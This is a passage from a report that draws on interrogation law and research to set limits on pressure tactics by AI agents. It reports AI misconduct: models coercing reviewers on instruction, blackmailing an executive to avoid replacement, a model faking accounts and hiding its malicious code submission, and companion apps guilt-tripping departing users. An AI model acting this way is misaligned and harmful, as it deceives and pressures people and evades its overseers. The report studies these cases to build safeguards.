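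One officer's account of the same conversation sounds much more like a warning. He said he told her that if they charged her, her state aid would probably stop and she would probably lose custody of her children. "We did not say if she cooperated they wouldn't be taken," he testified. He may have been right about what would follow a charge. But the officers controlled whether to bring her in, and in the same conversation he had offered to recommend leniency if she cooperated. She could easily infer that cooperating might help her keep her children.

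The Court found the confession coerced and set the conviction aside. It noted that three officers and a convicted felon had surrounded her in her own home, that she had no friend or adviser to turn to, and that she had no reason to doubt the police could do what they said. The last point also applies to AI agents, because a customer usually can't tell whether a company's agent has the power to cancel her mother's insurance. An empty threat may therefore frighten her as much as a real one.

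Lynumn's confession has never been proved false, but the justices noted that the other evidence was weak. Zeno had been out of sight for up to 20 minutes in a building with other flats where he could have got the package. The justices also refused to uphold the conviction on the basis of that evidence. American law has since become less strict. Kassin and colleagues note that, since *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), an appeal court may uphold a conviction despite a wrongly admitted confession if it judges the mistake harmless.

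The U.S. Supreme Court considered a threat against a suspect's wife in *Rogers v. Richmond* (1961), two years before *Lynumn*. Police in New Haven, Connecticut, had questioned Rogers for six hours about a fatal shooting without success when the assistant chief of police took over. Within Rogers's hearing, the assistant chief pretended to telephone other officers and tell them to stand ready to bring in Rogers's wife. Rogers said nothing for about an hour, then confessed when the assistant chief indicated that he was about to have her taken into custody. Rogers later testified that he wanted to spare his wife the journey because she had arthritis, and that the assistant chief had told him he would be "less than a man" if he let her be brought in. The assistant chief denied saying this or intending a threat.

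The trial judge let the jury hear the confession, partly because he thought the trick was unlikely to produce a false one. The Supreme Court held that this was the wrong test. The Constitution rules out a coerced confession because of how the police got it, whether or not it is true, since the state has to prove guilt with evidence it has obtained freely. The Court sent the case back on that ground and expressly did not decide whether the threat against Rogers's wife was enough to exclude the confession, so people who cite *Rogers* as a ban on threatening relatives overstate its holding.

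Rogers may well have been guilty. When police arrested him, he was carrying a revolver that ballistic tests tended to link to the killing. The ruling therefore supports an objection to threats that doesn't depend on their producing mistaken agreements. The objection applies even when an agent is confident the other party owes the money.

Rogers confessed again the next day, to a coroner who told him he could refuse to speak. A federal district judge later found that he did so because he feared police would take his wife and foster children into custody if he took back the first confession. An appeal court set those findings aside on procedural grounds, but the explanation is plausible. Telling someone he is free to refuse doesn't withdraw a threat someone else made. If one agent has threatened a customer's family, a polite message from another agent saying "there's no obligation" won't undo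 the threat.

### Third persons in the law on torture

International law also recognizes that one person's suffering can be used to pressure another. Article 1 of the United Nations' 1984 *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* defines torture as the intentional infliction of severe physical or mental pain for purposes such as getting a confession from the victim "or a third person". It also lists intimidating or coercing a third person as a purpose. Under this definition, interrogators who inflict severe pain on a man to make his brother talk are torturing the man, even if they want nothing from him.

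American law also covers threats against family members and other third parties. Section 2340 of Title 18, in the U.S. Code's *Torture* chapter, lists four causes of "severe mental pain or suffering". One is a threat to kill the listener imminently, and another is a threat that someone else will imminently suffer death or severe physical pain. The law treats both threats as injuries to the person who hears them.

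The two texts are useful here for the principle that a threat against one person can wrong another, which also applies to conduct far less serious than torture. Neither text comes close to covering a commercial chatbot, or even what happened to Beatrice Lynumn. The American definition requires prolonged mental harm, a victim in the offender's custody or physical control, and an offender acting with official authority ("under colour of law"). The American offence covers only acts outside the United States.

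### What agents do when told to threaten

*Inter-Agent Influence* provides the best evidence on threats between AI agents. Its researchers told one agent to get its way with another by persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared the results with runs in which it had no such instruction. They used five settings:

- An operations agent asks a compliance agent to approve a software feature that breaks European data-protection law.
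- A programmer agent asks a reviewer to release code with a security flaw.
- A report writer asks a methodology reviewer to pass a study of impulsive behaviour in dogs that departs from its registered plan without saying so.
- Two assistants negotiate a meeting time for their principals.
- Two research agents share a forum, and one tries to draw the other into a different line of work.

Persuasion, the only tactic tested in the last setting, made the target 21 percentage points more likely to change direction. In the other four settings, six models played the influencer and three played the target, with 100 runs for each pairing in each scenario.

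For coercion, the researchers gave the influencer ordinary office tools. It could file a delay report against the reviewer, log the review as blocking a release, or complain about a named human. In the dog study, that human was Dr Mara Ellison, a fictional scientist whose tenure depended on the paper. The prompt told the influencer to use coercive threats and do whatever it took, but left it to discover which threats would work. The target received an alert whenever the influencer used a tool against it, so it had reason to take the threats seriously.

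The first two columns below show how many percentage points the approval rate rose across the three review settings, from a baseline of about 8 per cent. The other columns cover the meeting negotiation, in which an agent scored 1 for its principal's preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a costly slot or no meeting.

| Instruction | Rise in approvals, all runs | Rise, runs where it tried and kept to the rules | Won preferred slot | No meeting agreed | Average score |
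|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.7% | 0% | 0.51 |
| Persuade | 18.9 | 17.7 | 36.3% | 34.9% | 0.51 |
| Deceive | 31.2 | 35.5 | 69.7% | 13.4% | 0.78 |
| Coerce | 5.7 | 15.0 | 53.5% | 44.7% | 0.54 |

The two estimates for coercion differ mainly because one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused nearly every time. The higher estimate excludes runs in which the model refused, so it no longer compares randomly assigned groups. A third calculation keeps the random assignment and gives 9.5 points, or about 6 after a further correction. All these figures may be somewhat high because a refusal ended a baseline run, while an instructed agent could keep trying.

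Coercion had no detectable effect on the data-protection reviewer, whose instructions left the most room for judgement. Coercion raised approvals by about 14 points in code review, where the reviewer had a written policy to ignore business pressure, and by 9 in methodology review. These results are roughly the reverse of what the researchers expected, since they had thought a reviewer with more discretion would be easier to coerce.

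In the negotiation, threats often won the preferred slot, but almost as often they led to no meeting at all. One slot was always acceptable to both principals, and agents not told to apply influence agreed on an acceptable time in 97 per cent of runs. Coercive agents were told not to concede. Two of the target models accepted their demand in 73 and 79 per cent of runs, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 13 per cent, and 83 per cent of its negotiations ended without a meeting. The breakdown rate is probably too high, because the coercion runs mistakenly stopped after eight messages instead of twelve. Even so, a principal who tells an agent to threaten people can't count on benefiting from it.

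Across the three review settings, the influencer used a tool to impose a penalty in 65 per cent of the coercion runs. It made a conditional threat against the reviewer in 54 per cent, punished more than once in 44 per cent, and made a collateral threat against a named person in 40 per cent. The last figure may include some statements that are warnings under this report's definition, because the study defined a collateral threat as saying that a named person would suffer if the reviewer refused, whoever would cause the harm. Dr Ellison's career, for example, did depend on the paper. The instructions to human raters were more careful and excluded pressure in which the agent itself would cause no harm, such as a release train that leaves on Friday.

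Some models made threats far more often than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6, from Google, xAI and Moonshot, made threats in nearly every run, and in 64 to 91 per cent of runs they used a tool that put a named human at greater risk. Anthropic's two models had more than 2,200 coercion runs each. Claude Opus 4.6 made a threat in 17 of its runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in four, always in the meeting negotiation. In about a quarter of the review runs, the Claude models used a tool that could punish the reviewer, almost always to log the review as blocking a release. This is a routine step in software work, and it is debatable whether it was coercive.

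Models that threatened more often did not win more approvals. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 each won approval in 18 per cent of coercion runs, although one almost never threatened the reviewer and the other did so 98 per cent of the time. Gemini and Grok, which threatened in every run, won approval in 13 and 12 per cent. When a reviewer refused a request after a threat, it identified the coercion 80 per cent of the time, and 77 per cent of the time it said the coercion did not affect its decision. It usually held to this position even when refusing put the named human at risk.

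The reviewers found lies harder to resist. In the runs where the influencer had permission to deceive, requests that contained a false claim succeeded 43 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for those without one. Nobody randomized which runs contained lies, so the gap may not be due to the lies alone, but it fits the much larger overall effect of deception. Lies also appeared in the other groups. Despite an instruction not to make things up, 42 per cent of the coercion runs contained a false claim, so even the modest effect of coercion may not be due to the threats.

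None of the approvals that mentioned a threat gave it as a reason, but this doesn't show that threats have no influence on AI agents. A reviewer that has given in to a threat may still cite the arguments it heard, as people do to save face. The result is even weaker evidence about people, who have far more to lose than a reviewing agent does.

The frequencies also don't measure how often these models threaten anyone in ordinary use. The researchers told the models to coerce, while the comparison agents had no such instruction and were told to accept the reviewer's decision. The experiment measures whether a model can and will make threats when asked. That still matters, because a company that wants a ruthless debt collector will instruct the model to coerce people.

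### Threats nobody asked for

The best-known evidence of unprompted threats comes from experiments that Lynch and colleagues published with Anthropic in 2025. They gave each model control of email at a fictional company, where it learned from the messages that an executive was about to have it replaced and was having an affair. Nobody told the models to threaten him, but in one version Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and several models from other companies did so in most of theirs. They threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the replacement, although the two were unrelated. Exposure would have hurt his family as well as him.

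The researchers had designed the story to leave the model few other ways of saving itself, so the percentages don't estimate how often assistants in real use blackmail people. The experiment did show that a model could find leverage and use it on its own initiative. Those models are now old, and the later Claude models in *Inter-Agent Influence* hardly ever threatened anyone, even under orders. That is encouraging, but the later models weren't facing replacement, so the two results aren't directly comparable. *Inter-Agent Influence* also notes that models have made threats, and carried them out, in simulated war games.

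At least one case outside the laboratory has been widely reported. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting software Matplotlib, reported that an AI agent had published a blog post attacking him by name after he rejected code it had submitted. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the agent's owner was involved, so the case is weak evidence about what agents do unprompted.

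Under the definitions used here, the post was not a conditional threat, because the agent retaliated after the refusal instead of threatening to do so beforehand. The post could still put pressure on the next maintainer, who now knows that refusing may lead to a similar post. An agent that can publish, send email or file complaints can punish people without threatening them, and anyone who checks only what it says to them will miss the punishment.

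## Fatigue, isolation and repeated requests

An AI agent can wear someone down without lies or threats by continuing to ask. If every refusal brings another message and only agreement ends the conversation, a customer has a reason to agree even if she doesn't want what the agent is offering, because agreeing stops the messages. The agent can get her agreement by persisting rather than by making a better argument, and persisting takes software few resources.

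Interrogators also use time to put pressure on suspects. The Reid manual advises questioning suspects alone in a small, bare, soundproofed room, away from family and friends. As the hours pass, a tired suspect finds it harder to think about long-term consequences, and nobody is there to tell him to stop talking. Ending the questioning becomes a reward in itself. Gisli Gudjonsson found that some suspects had confessed falsely so they could sleep, make a phone call, go home or get drugs.

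### Sixteen hours

Kassin and colleagues report that in observational studies from the United States and Britain, the vast majority of interrogations lasted between about half an hour and two hours. In a survey, 631 North American investigators put the average at 1.6 hours. Interrogations averaged 16.3 hours in the 47 cases for which Steven Drizin and Richard Leo's archive of 125 proven false confessions gives a length. About a third lasted 6 to 12 hours, and 39 per cent lasted 12 to 24 hours.

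We can't tell from these figures how much risk each extra hour adds. Drizin and Leo collected only cases that ended in a false confession, so their archive leaves out innocent people who held out for 16 hours and went home. Long questioning may cause false confessions, but innocent suspects may also be questioned for longer because they have nothing to admit and keep denying the crime. Police probably also spend longer on murders, which make up much of the archive. The 16.3 hours also include any breaks. Still, the gap is so wide that a very long interrogation is a good reason to distrust the confession.

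There is less direct evidence on isolation. In one experiment that Kassin and colleagues describe, people who faced a physical stressor alone had larger rises in blood pressure and cortisol, a stress hormone, than people with a supportive companion. This suggests that being alone makes stress harder to bear, though the experiment didn't test whether isolation makes people confess. A companion can also offer a second opinion, which is probably more important than emotional support in a contract dispute.

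### One night without sleep

*Sleep deprivation and false confessions* (Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2016) reports a direct test of sleep loss with 88 students at Michigan State University. The researchers had the students work at computers and repeatedly warned them never to press the Escape key. About a week later, half of the students slept for eight hours in laboratory bedrooms while the other half stayed awake all night under supervision. In the morning, the researchers gave each student a false statement that they had pressed the key during the first visit and compromised the study's data, and asked them to sign it by typing their name. If a student refused, the researchers immediately showed the statement again and encouraged the student to sign.

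| | Signed at the first request | First-time refusers who signed when asked again | Signed in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slept | 18% (8 of 44) | 25% (9 of 36) | 39% |
| Awake all night | 50% (22 of 44) | 36% (8 of 22) | 68% |

At the first request, the odds of signing were 4.5 times as high for students who had stayed awake as for those who had slept (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 11.8). Mood doesn't seem to explain the difference, since students who signed felt no better or worse than those who refused. Careless reading doesn't seem to explain it either, because only two students failed a comprehension check and excluding them didn't change the result. Frenda and colleagues suggest that sleep loss makes people worse at foreseeing consequences, controlling impulses and resisting suggestion. The effect was much stronger among students who had earlier given intuitive but wrong answers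 to a set of puzzles.

The middle column is just as relevant to AI agents. The second request contained no new evidence, yet a quarter of the well-rested students who had refused the first time signed. The experiment had no group that got extra time without a second request, so some might have changed their minds anyway. Either way, the statement was false, so every extra signature was a mistake.

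All 88 students were innocent, so the experiment can't show whether sleep loss also increases true confessions. The students didn't know what would happen if they signed, and none gave the detailed story that police usually want. A customer at midnight, unlike the students kept awake, has usually slept the night before. Across both groups, students who described themselves as very sleepy had 4.5 times the odds of signing, so milder tiredness may matter too, although many of the sleepiest had presumably been awake all night.

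### People who give way more easily

Some people give way sooner than others even when they are rested. Gudjonsson's suggestibility scales measure "yield", how often a person accepts what a misleading question implies, and "shift", how often the person changes an answer after being told the first attempt wasn't good enough. A separate questionnaire measures compliance, the tendency to go along with a request despite privately disagreeing, in order to get some immediate gain.

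Kassin and colleagues cite a 2021 meta-analysis that linked suggestibility and compliance to false confessions. In field studies, people who may have confessed falsely scored 1.09 standard deviations higher than others on suggestibility and 1.28 higher on compliance. In experiments, only the difference in suggestibility was significant, and it was much smaller (0.33). The field studies probably overstate the link, since researchers often can't establish that a disputed confession was false. Experiments may understate it because they can apply only mild pressure. Intellectual disability, autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) also raise the risk, for different reasons. People with ADHD, for example, may say something incriminating on impulse.

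A persistent agent exploits "shift", the tendency to change an answer under pressure. When a customer says she doesn't want the insurance and the agent replies, "Are you sure?", she gathers that her answer was wrong. Most people will dismiss this, but those who shift easily will not, and the agent can't tell which kind of customer she is. An agent that learns from its sales may even find that certain customers say yes on the third request, and start asking them three times. A limit on repeated requests therefore has to cover everyone, because an agent that first had to identify vulnerable people would miss many of them.

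### Small steps and polite requests

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, first published in 1963, are the classic study of stepwise demands. An experimenter told each participant to give another person an electric shock for every wrong answer and to raise the voltage each time. The shocks were fake, but the participants didn't know that. When someone hesitated, the experimenter used scripted replies, starting with "Please continue". In the first experiment, 65 per cent went all the way to 450 volts.

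Kassin and colleagues find striking parallels between interrogation and Milgram's obedience experiments. In both, an authority figure isolates someone in a special room, gets an initial agreement to take part, misleads the person about what is happening, and makes a series of demands without wavering, each slightly larger than the last. For example, a suspect who has admitted being in the street is closer to admitting that he was in the house.

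Milgram's basic result has held up fairly well. In Jerry Burger's 2009 partial replication, 70 per cent of participants were ready to go past 150 volts, where he stopped for ethical reasons, compared with 82.5 per cent of Milgram's. Researchers still argue about why people obeyed, and the comparison with interrogation is only an analogy. The analogy is weaker still for chatbots. When Milgram's experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of participants went to the end, so text on a screen may have much less force than a person in the room.

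Salespeople use a gentler version called the foot-in-the-door technique, in which a small request prepares the way for a large one. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser telephoned Californian housewives and asked whether a team of men could spend two hours going through their cupboards to list household products. The request was accepted by 22 per cent of the women who had not been contacted before, and by 53 per cent of those who had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier. But a 1983 review by Arthur Beaman and others found that the technique's average effect was small and that nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the opposite one.

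An insurance agent might ask a customer for her postcode, offer to save the quote, request her card number "to hold the price", and then tell her the policy has started. She would have agreed to each step without getting a chance to refuse the policy. Asking for things in order isn't wrong in itself, since every form does it, but the agent should say at the start that the steps lead to buying a policy.

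A single polite request can be hard to refuse too. Roseanna Sommers and Vanessa Bohns reported in 2019 that they had asked people in a laboratory to unlock their phones and hand them over for an experimenter to search in another room. Of the first 103 people they asked, 100 did so. Most people in a separate group, who only imagined the request, thought a reasonable person would refuse. This group also imagined feeling freer to say no than the people who faced the request actually felt. In a second experiment, telling people that they could refuse made no significant difference.

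Both experiments were preregistered and found the same gap between observers and participants, but one team ran them both and made every request face to face. If the gap also exists in chat, a manager who reads a transcript and thinks "she could have just said no" will tend to underestimate the pressure on her. An agent also has to stop asking rather than make a fourth request and add "no obligation, of course", because the added words don't make up for the request.

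### Goodbyes that don't end the conversation

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, and most make more money the longer people talk. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what happens when a user tries to leave. They first looked at conversations with three chatbots, including a wellness companion called Flourish, and found that between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent contained a goodbye. The share rose with the length of the conversation and passed half in some of the longest, so the most involved users were also the most likely to announce that they were leaving.

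The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user on six companion apps, including Flourish. In each conversation, GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges. The researchers classified the apps' 1,200 replies to these goodbyes. The 2025 working paper reports that 43 per cent used a manipulative tactic, while a later summary, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), gives the figure as "over one-third". Five of the six companies used such tactics, according to Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025).

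Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), and some begged. Others ignored the goodbye or wrote as though the user needed permission to go, in one case by describing the chatbot grabbing the user's arm. These are pressure tactics because they make leaving unpleasant. A hook such as "Before you go, there's something I want to tell you" is harder to classify. It is better described as a lure because it makes staying attractive rather than leaving unpleasant, and it is also a lie if the chatbot has nothing to tell.

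De Freitas and colleagues ran experiments with 3,300 American adults to test whether the tactics worked. People who received a manipulative farewell stayed longer than those who received a plain one, with up to 14 times as much activity after the goodbye. The baseline for that figure is low because people who have said goodbye don't usually write much more. People kept talking out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. A company that judges its chatbot by minutes of use would therefore count somebody who stayed to argue as a success.

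The same tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticize it to others, especially when the language was needy or coercive. This gives companies a selfish reason to avoid such language, but it may not be enough, because they see the extra minutes of use the same day and don't see the lost customer until months later.

The experiments measured time spent and messages sent, which are fairly trivial harms for most people. But an assistant could use the same moment to ask for money or a subscription renewal. Guilt may also keep a user from people who could advise her. A message such as "You don't need to bother your sister with this, I understand you better" would isolate her about as effectively as text can.

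### Small requests between models

Sakhawat, Sadab and Fahim (2026), in *AREG*, tested repeated requests in a game between language models. One model played a friendly fundraiser or salesperson. The other had an imaginary $100 of lottery winnings and tried to keep it. They had up to ten turns, and a third model recorded every unconditional promise to pay. Eight models played each other in both roles in 280 games.

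Persuaders that made three or more incremental requests were 61.4 per cent effective, compared with 22.2 per cent for those that made a single lump-sum demand. This fits the foot-in-the-door idea, but the persuaders chose their own strategies. A model that got $10 at the first attempt had an obvious reason to ask for more, so early success may have led to more requests, in addition to any effect the requests had on success. An experiment that assigned the number of requests at random would show whether making more requests increases effectiveness.

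The timing of the transfers suggests that persistence did not wear the models down. More than half (57.5 per cent) came in the first three turns, and after the fifth turn the chance of another transfer was below 4 per cent. A person who is tired at one in the morning may show quite a different pattern. For an agent bargaining with another agent, small early concessions look like a bigger danger than requests repeated over many messages.

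Models that asked for proof, such as the fundraiser's credentials, tended to keep more of their money (a correlation of 0.38). Flat refusals were associated with slightly worse results (−0.14), perhaps because models under heavier pressure refused more often. These are only correlations, but a request for proof makes the other side produce something new, while after a flat refusal it can simply repeat its request.

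### One agent posing as several people

A rule that limits how often an agent may ask is easy to evade if the agent can pretend to be somebody else. This happened in July 2026 during a hacking exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, several models were told to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The models had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the model to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules.

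In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the exercise. AISI (2026) says the model then created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that the model told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

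*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. The runs took place under unusual conditions, so they don't show how often a deployed assistant would do this. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. AISI names the model's persistence at a hard task as one cause, but adds that the model sometimes behaved this way even when it had the instructions it needed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in later simulations the model often continued its attack in situations where it said, when asked separately, that continuing would harm real people.

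The fake accounts were mainly a deception, but they also let the agent repeat its request under other names. A maintainer who has turned down one stranger can feel confident in that decision. If several others then appear to want the same change, he has to refuse each of them and may start to wonder whether he is being unreasonable. Social psychologists have long argued that pressure is stronger when more people apply it, and an agent can raise the apparent number of people by registering more accounts.

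AISI also found that one agent had left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and that later agents found and used them. Any count of requests therefore has to include all those made for one principal, whichever agent or account makes them.

### Limits that a clock and a counter can check

English police law offers a model. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act (PACE) requires eight hours of rest a day for detained suspects, and its codes provide for short breaks about every two hours. The rest rule doesn't depend on whether the suspect seems tired, which he might hide and an eager detective might overlook. Anyone with the custody record can check whether he got his eight hours. PACE also gives suspects access to a lawyer, so that they need not decide alone.

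An agent's developer could set similar limits:

| Situation | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| The person has clearly said no | No further request for the same thing on the same terms, unless the person reopens the subject |
| The answer is unclear | One question to find out what the person meant |
| The request has several steps | A statement of the full commitment before the first step |
| The decision is costly or hard to reverse | An offer to pause, with the same terms available for at least 24 hours |
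| It is between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. where the person lives | No unprompted sales or payment requests |
| The person wants advice | A written copy to share, and no attempt to discourage it |
| The person says goodbye | One short reply, with no question or request |

The numbers are judgements. No experiment shows that 24 hours is better than 12, or that one repeated request does serious harm, and laws that cap debt collectors' calls have to draw similarly arbitrary lines. Allowing no further requests after a clear no has a practical advantage, because an agent rewarded for sales would probably learn to ask three times if the limit were three.

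The limit will prevent some good agreements, since people sometimes change their minds. But the agent can say once, "If you change your mind, it's under Plans in the app," so a customer who later wants the upgrade can still get it without being asked again.

The overnight limit restricts what the agent may ask for, but adults can still make their own choices at night. Suppose a man opens a lending app at 1.40 a.m. and asks to borrow £2,000. The agent can show him the cost and say, "I've saved your application. The rate will be the same until tomorrow evening, so you can sleep on it or show it to someone." If his boiler has broken and he wants the money now, he can go ahead. The agent would be wrong to invent a midnight deadline, or to message him at that hour because he borrowed late at night last time.

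Limits like these stop only one kind of pressure, since a well-rested customer can still believe a lie. A pause also helps only if the person is free to use it. An agent that offers a day to think and then sends four reminders is still pressuring the person.

### When asking again is fair

A second request is sometimes useful. If a woman turns down a broadband upgrade because it costs £38 a month, and the price later falls to £29, the company's agent can tell her, unless she has asked it not to contact her. It should mention the change once and accept her answer.

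The information must be new to the agent as well as to her. If the agent could have offered £29 in January but held it back for a second attempt, the offer is only an excuse to ask again. Rewording the January request, for example as "Have you thought about how slow your connection is?", doesn't count either, and neither does a fact that has no bearing on why she refused.

Agents need more freedom to repeat requests when they are bargaining. A seller's agent whose £900 offer is refused may offer £870, then £850, because each figure is a different deal and the buyer's agent expects another offer. Once the buyer's agent says that its principal won't go above £700 and that the talks are over, the seller's agent can leave a final offer open, but it shouldn't keep writing to argue for £850 or message the buyer directly.

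Asking for facts is different from asking for agreement. If a claimant says his car was parked but the repair report describes a collision at speed, an insurer's AI agent may, like a PEACE interviewer, go back to him, show him the report and ask him to explain the difference. If he gives the same answer again, the agent should record it and pass the claim to someone who can inspect the car, because further questions will test his patience more than they clarify what happened.

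## Which tactics an assistant or negotiating agent should refuse

The findings can be summarized as one rule: an agent must not use a pressure tactic to get an agreement, an admission or a payment, whoever it acts for and whoever it is talking to. This rule is hard to apply to a particular message because the same words can be pressure in one conversation and useful information in another, so the table below gives a yes-or-no test for each tactic. If the answer is yes, the agent should rewrite the line or leave it out.

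The last column shows the kind of support for each row. "Experiments" means researchers tried the tactic on people and measured an effect. "Cases and law" means the support is from real interrogations, court rulings or statutes, and "analogy" means the tactic resembles another one with better evidence.

| What the agent does | Test | Example to refuse | Nearest permitted conduct | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
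| Minimization: makes agreeing sound less serious than it is | Would the line sound absurd next to a list of everything that follows from agreeing? | "It's only a signature so I can close the ticket." | State the consequences, then offer any comfort that is still true | Experiments |
| Paid admission: offers a benefit for saying that something happened | Does the benefit depend on the person's account of the facts? | "Say you dropped it and I'll refund half." | "I can refund half. You don't need to say how it broke." | Experiments |
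| Maximization: exaggerates the seriousness or won't hear a denial | Is the matter milder than the agent says, or has the agent ignored an answer? | "Nobody is going to believe that story." | Give the actual cost and record the denial | Cases; few experiments on it alone |
| False evidence | Does the agent lack a real source for the claim? | "Your phone's location puts you in the shop." | Show the real record and say what it can't prove | Experiments and cases |
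| Bluff, or asking too early | Is the check invented, or is the agent asking before a real one is finished? | "The engineer's report comes on Monday, so you may as well accept now." | Wait for the result | Experiments and a case |
| Invented deadline, policy or authority | Would the limit disappear if the person ignored it? | "My manager only approved this rate until noon." | Give real limits and say who set them | Analogy with false evidence; consumer law |
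| Conditional threat | Does the agent's side control the cost and want it mainly as leverage? | "Withdraw the review or we'll cancel your warranty." | Say what the principal will do in any case, and how to dispute it | Cases and law |
| Collateral threat | Would that cost fall on somebody else? | "Your sister works for us, doesn't she?" | Leave the other person out of it | Cases and law |
| Repeated request | Has the person already refused the same thing on the same terms? | "Let me ask you one last time." | Say where to find the offer later | Suggestive experiment; analogy |
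| Hidden steps | Will the person learn the full commitment only after the first yes? | "Let's just start with your date of birth." | Say at the start what the steps lead to | Analogy |
| Holding or isolating | Does the agent discourage leaving or taking advice? | "A solicitor will only complicate this." | A short goodbye, or a written copy to show someone | Experiments on goodbyes; cases on isolation |
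| Using exhaustion | Did the agent pick this moment because the person is tired or upset? | An upgrade offer at 3 a.m. to a man who has just said he can't sleep | Keep the offer until morning | Experiments on sleep loss |
| Posing as several people | Do several voices belong to one principal without saying so? | A second account writes, "I agree with her, please approve it." | One agent that says whom it acts for | Analogy; one incident |

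The paid-admission row, which is based on the deal in the cheating experiment, still leaves room for compromise. Agents need to be able to settle disputes, as lawyers routinely do "without admission of liability". A shop can pay half the price of a broken kettle without anyone saying who broke it. But if the money depends on what the customer says happened, the shop is paying for a statement of fact, which may be false.

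An agent won't always know enough to apply these tests. A seller might tell her agent that another buyer has offered £8,000, and the agent may have no way of checking. It should then present the claim as hers: "My client tells me she has an offer of £8,000." If she asks it to make the offer up, or its own records show that no such offer exists, it should refuse to mention one.

If better evidence appears, developers should first revise the rows that rest on analogy. An invented deadline is a lie whether or not it works, so weak evidence about its effects is no reason to permit it. Evidence matters more for hidden steps and repeated requests, because an agent can use them without saying anything false, and the case against them then depends on how they affect people.

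### What the written rules already cover

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, asks them to avoid actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". Its honesty principles, quoted in thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, include "Non-deceptive" and "Non-manipulative". The constitution gives false urgency, exploited emotions and threats as examples of manipulation, and a business that deploys Claude can't remove users' protection against them. This protects users from most of the tactics in the table. The other side in a negotiation is usually not a user, and the constitution asks Claude to be honest and considerate toward that side without representing its interests. That rules out invented bids but doesn't determine how many times Claude may ask.

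OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In its 2025 versions, the assistant should by default not mislead the user, either with false statements or by leaving out context that matters. It also must not manipulate users to pursue its own agenda. A gym's retention agent is pursuing the gym's agenda, so the general honesty rule is the main limit on its tactics. That rule may not stop the agent from asking a customer seven times whether they are sure, because repeating the question isn't lying.

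Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) runs to 37 pages and is intended to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). A Ukrainian news report describes its main provisions (Сизов, 2026, *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей*). The code takes priority over users' preferences and any particular task, and its absolute limits cover cyberattacks, nuclear weapons and deepfakes. It also forbids the models to use deception or collusion to escape human control. None of these provisions would prohibit an agent from falsely telling a customer that a price ends at midnight.

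Two other company documents treat manipulation as a model capability. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists "Harmful manipulation" among its capability thresholds, alongside offensive cyberoperations and weapons. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes a similar exploratory threshold at Google DeepMind, which tracks models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour and cause severe harm. These thresholds help a company decide whether a model needs more safeguards before release, but they don't specify what a refund assistant should write.

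The EU AI Act goes further than any of these because it is law. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. A regulator has to establish that the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, that it leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that this decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the ban does not cover lawful persuasion, but it can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques in training, even if nobody intended that.

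The last condition excludes much of what the table lists. An agent that invents a recording to collect a €30 fee has probably not caused significant harm, but the same lie would meet the condition if it led a man to sign away his house. Since the article also protects groups, a regulator might try to add up small losses across many people. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It could apply to an agent that singles out people in debt, but it also requires significant harm.

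Older consumer law fits the table better. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) bans aggressive practices, meaning harassment, coercion or undue influence that significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice and leads to a decision the consumer would not otherwise have made. Courts look at timing and persistence, threatening language, the use of a person's misfortune, obstacles to cancelling, and threats of action the trader can't legally take. The directive also lists practices that are always unfair, including falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time, repeatedly sending unwanted messages, and telling a customer that the salesperson's job depends on the sale, even if it does.

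Minimization has the patchiest legal coverage. The directive treats a sales message as misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive, even when every statement in it is correct, so it should cover a seller who describes an offer as "just a little trial" when a year's contract follows. But it only protects consumers dealing with traders, so it doesn't help the shop assistant whose employer's HR system prompts her to admit "borrowing" from the till, or a company whose buying agent is told that a clause is "standard wording". Losing her job may well be significant harm under the AI Act, but her employer could argue that a sympathetic remark was not a purposefully manipulative technique.

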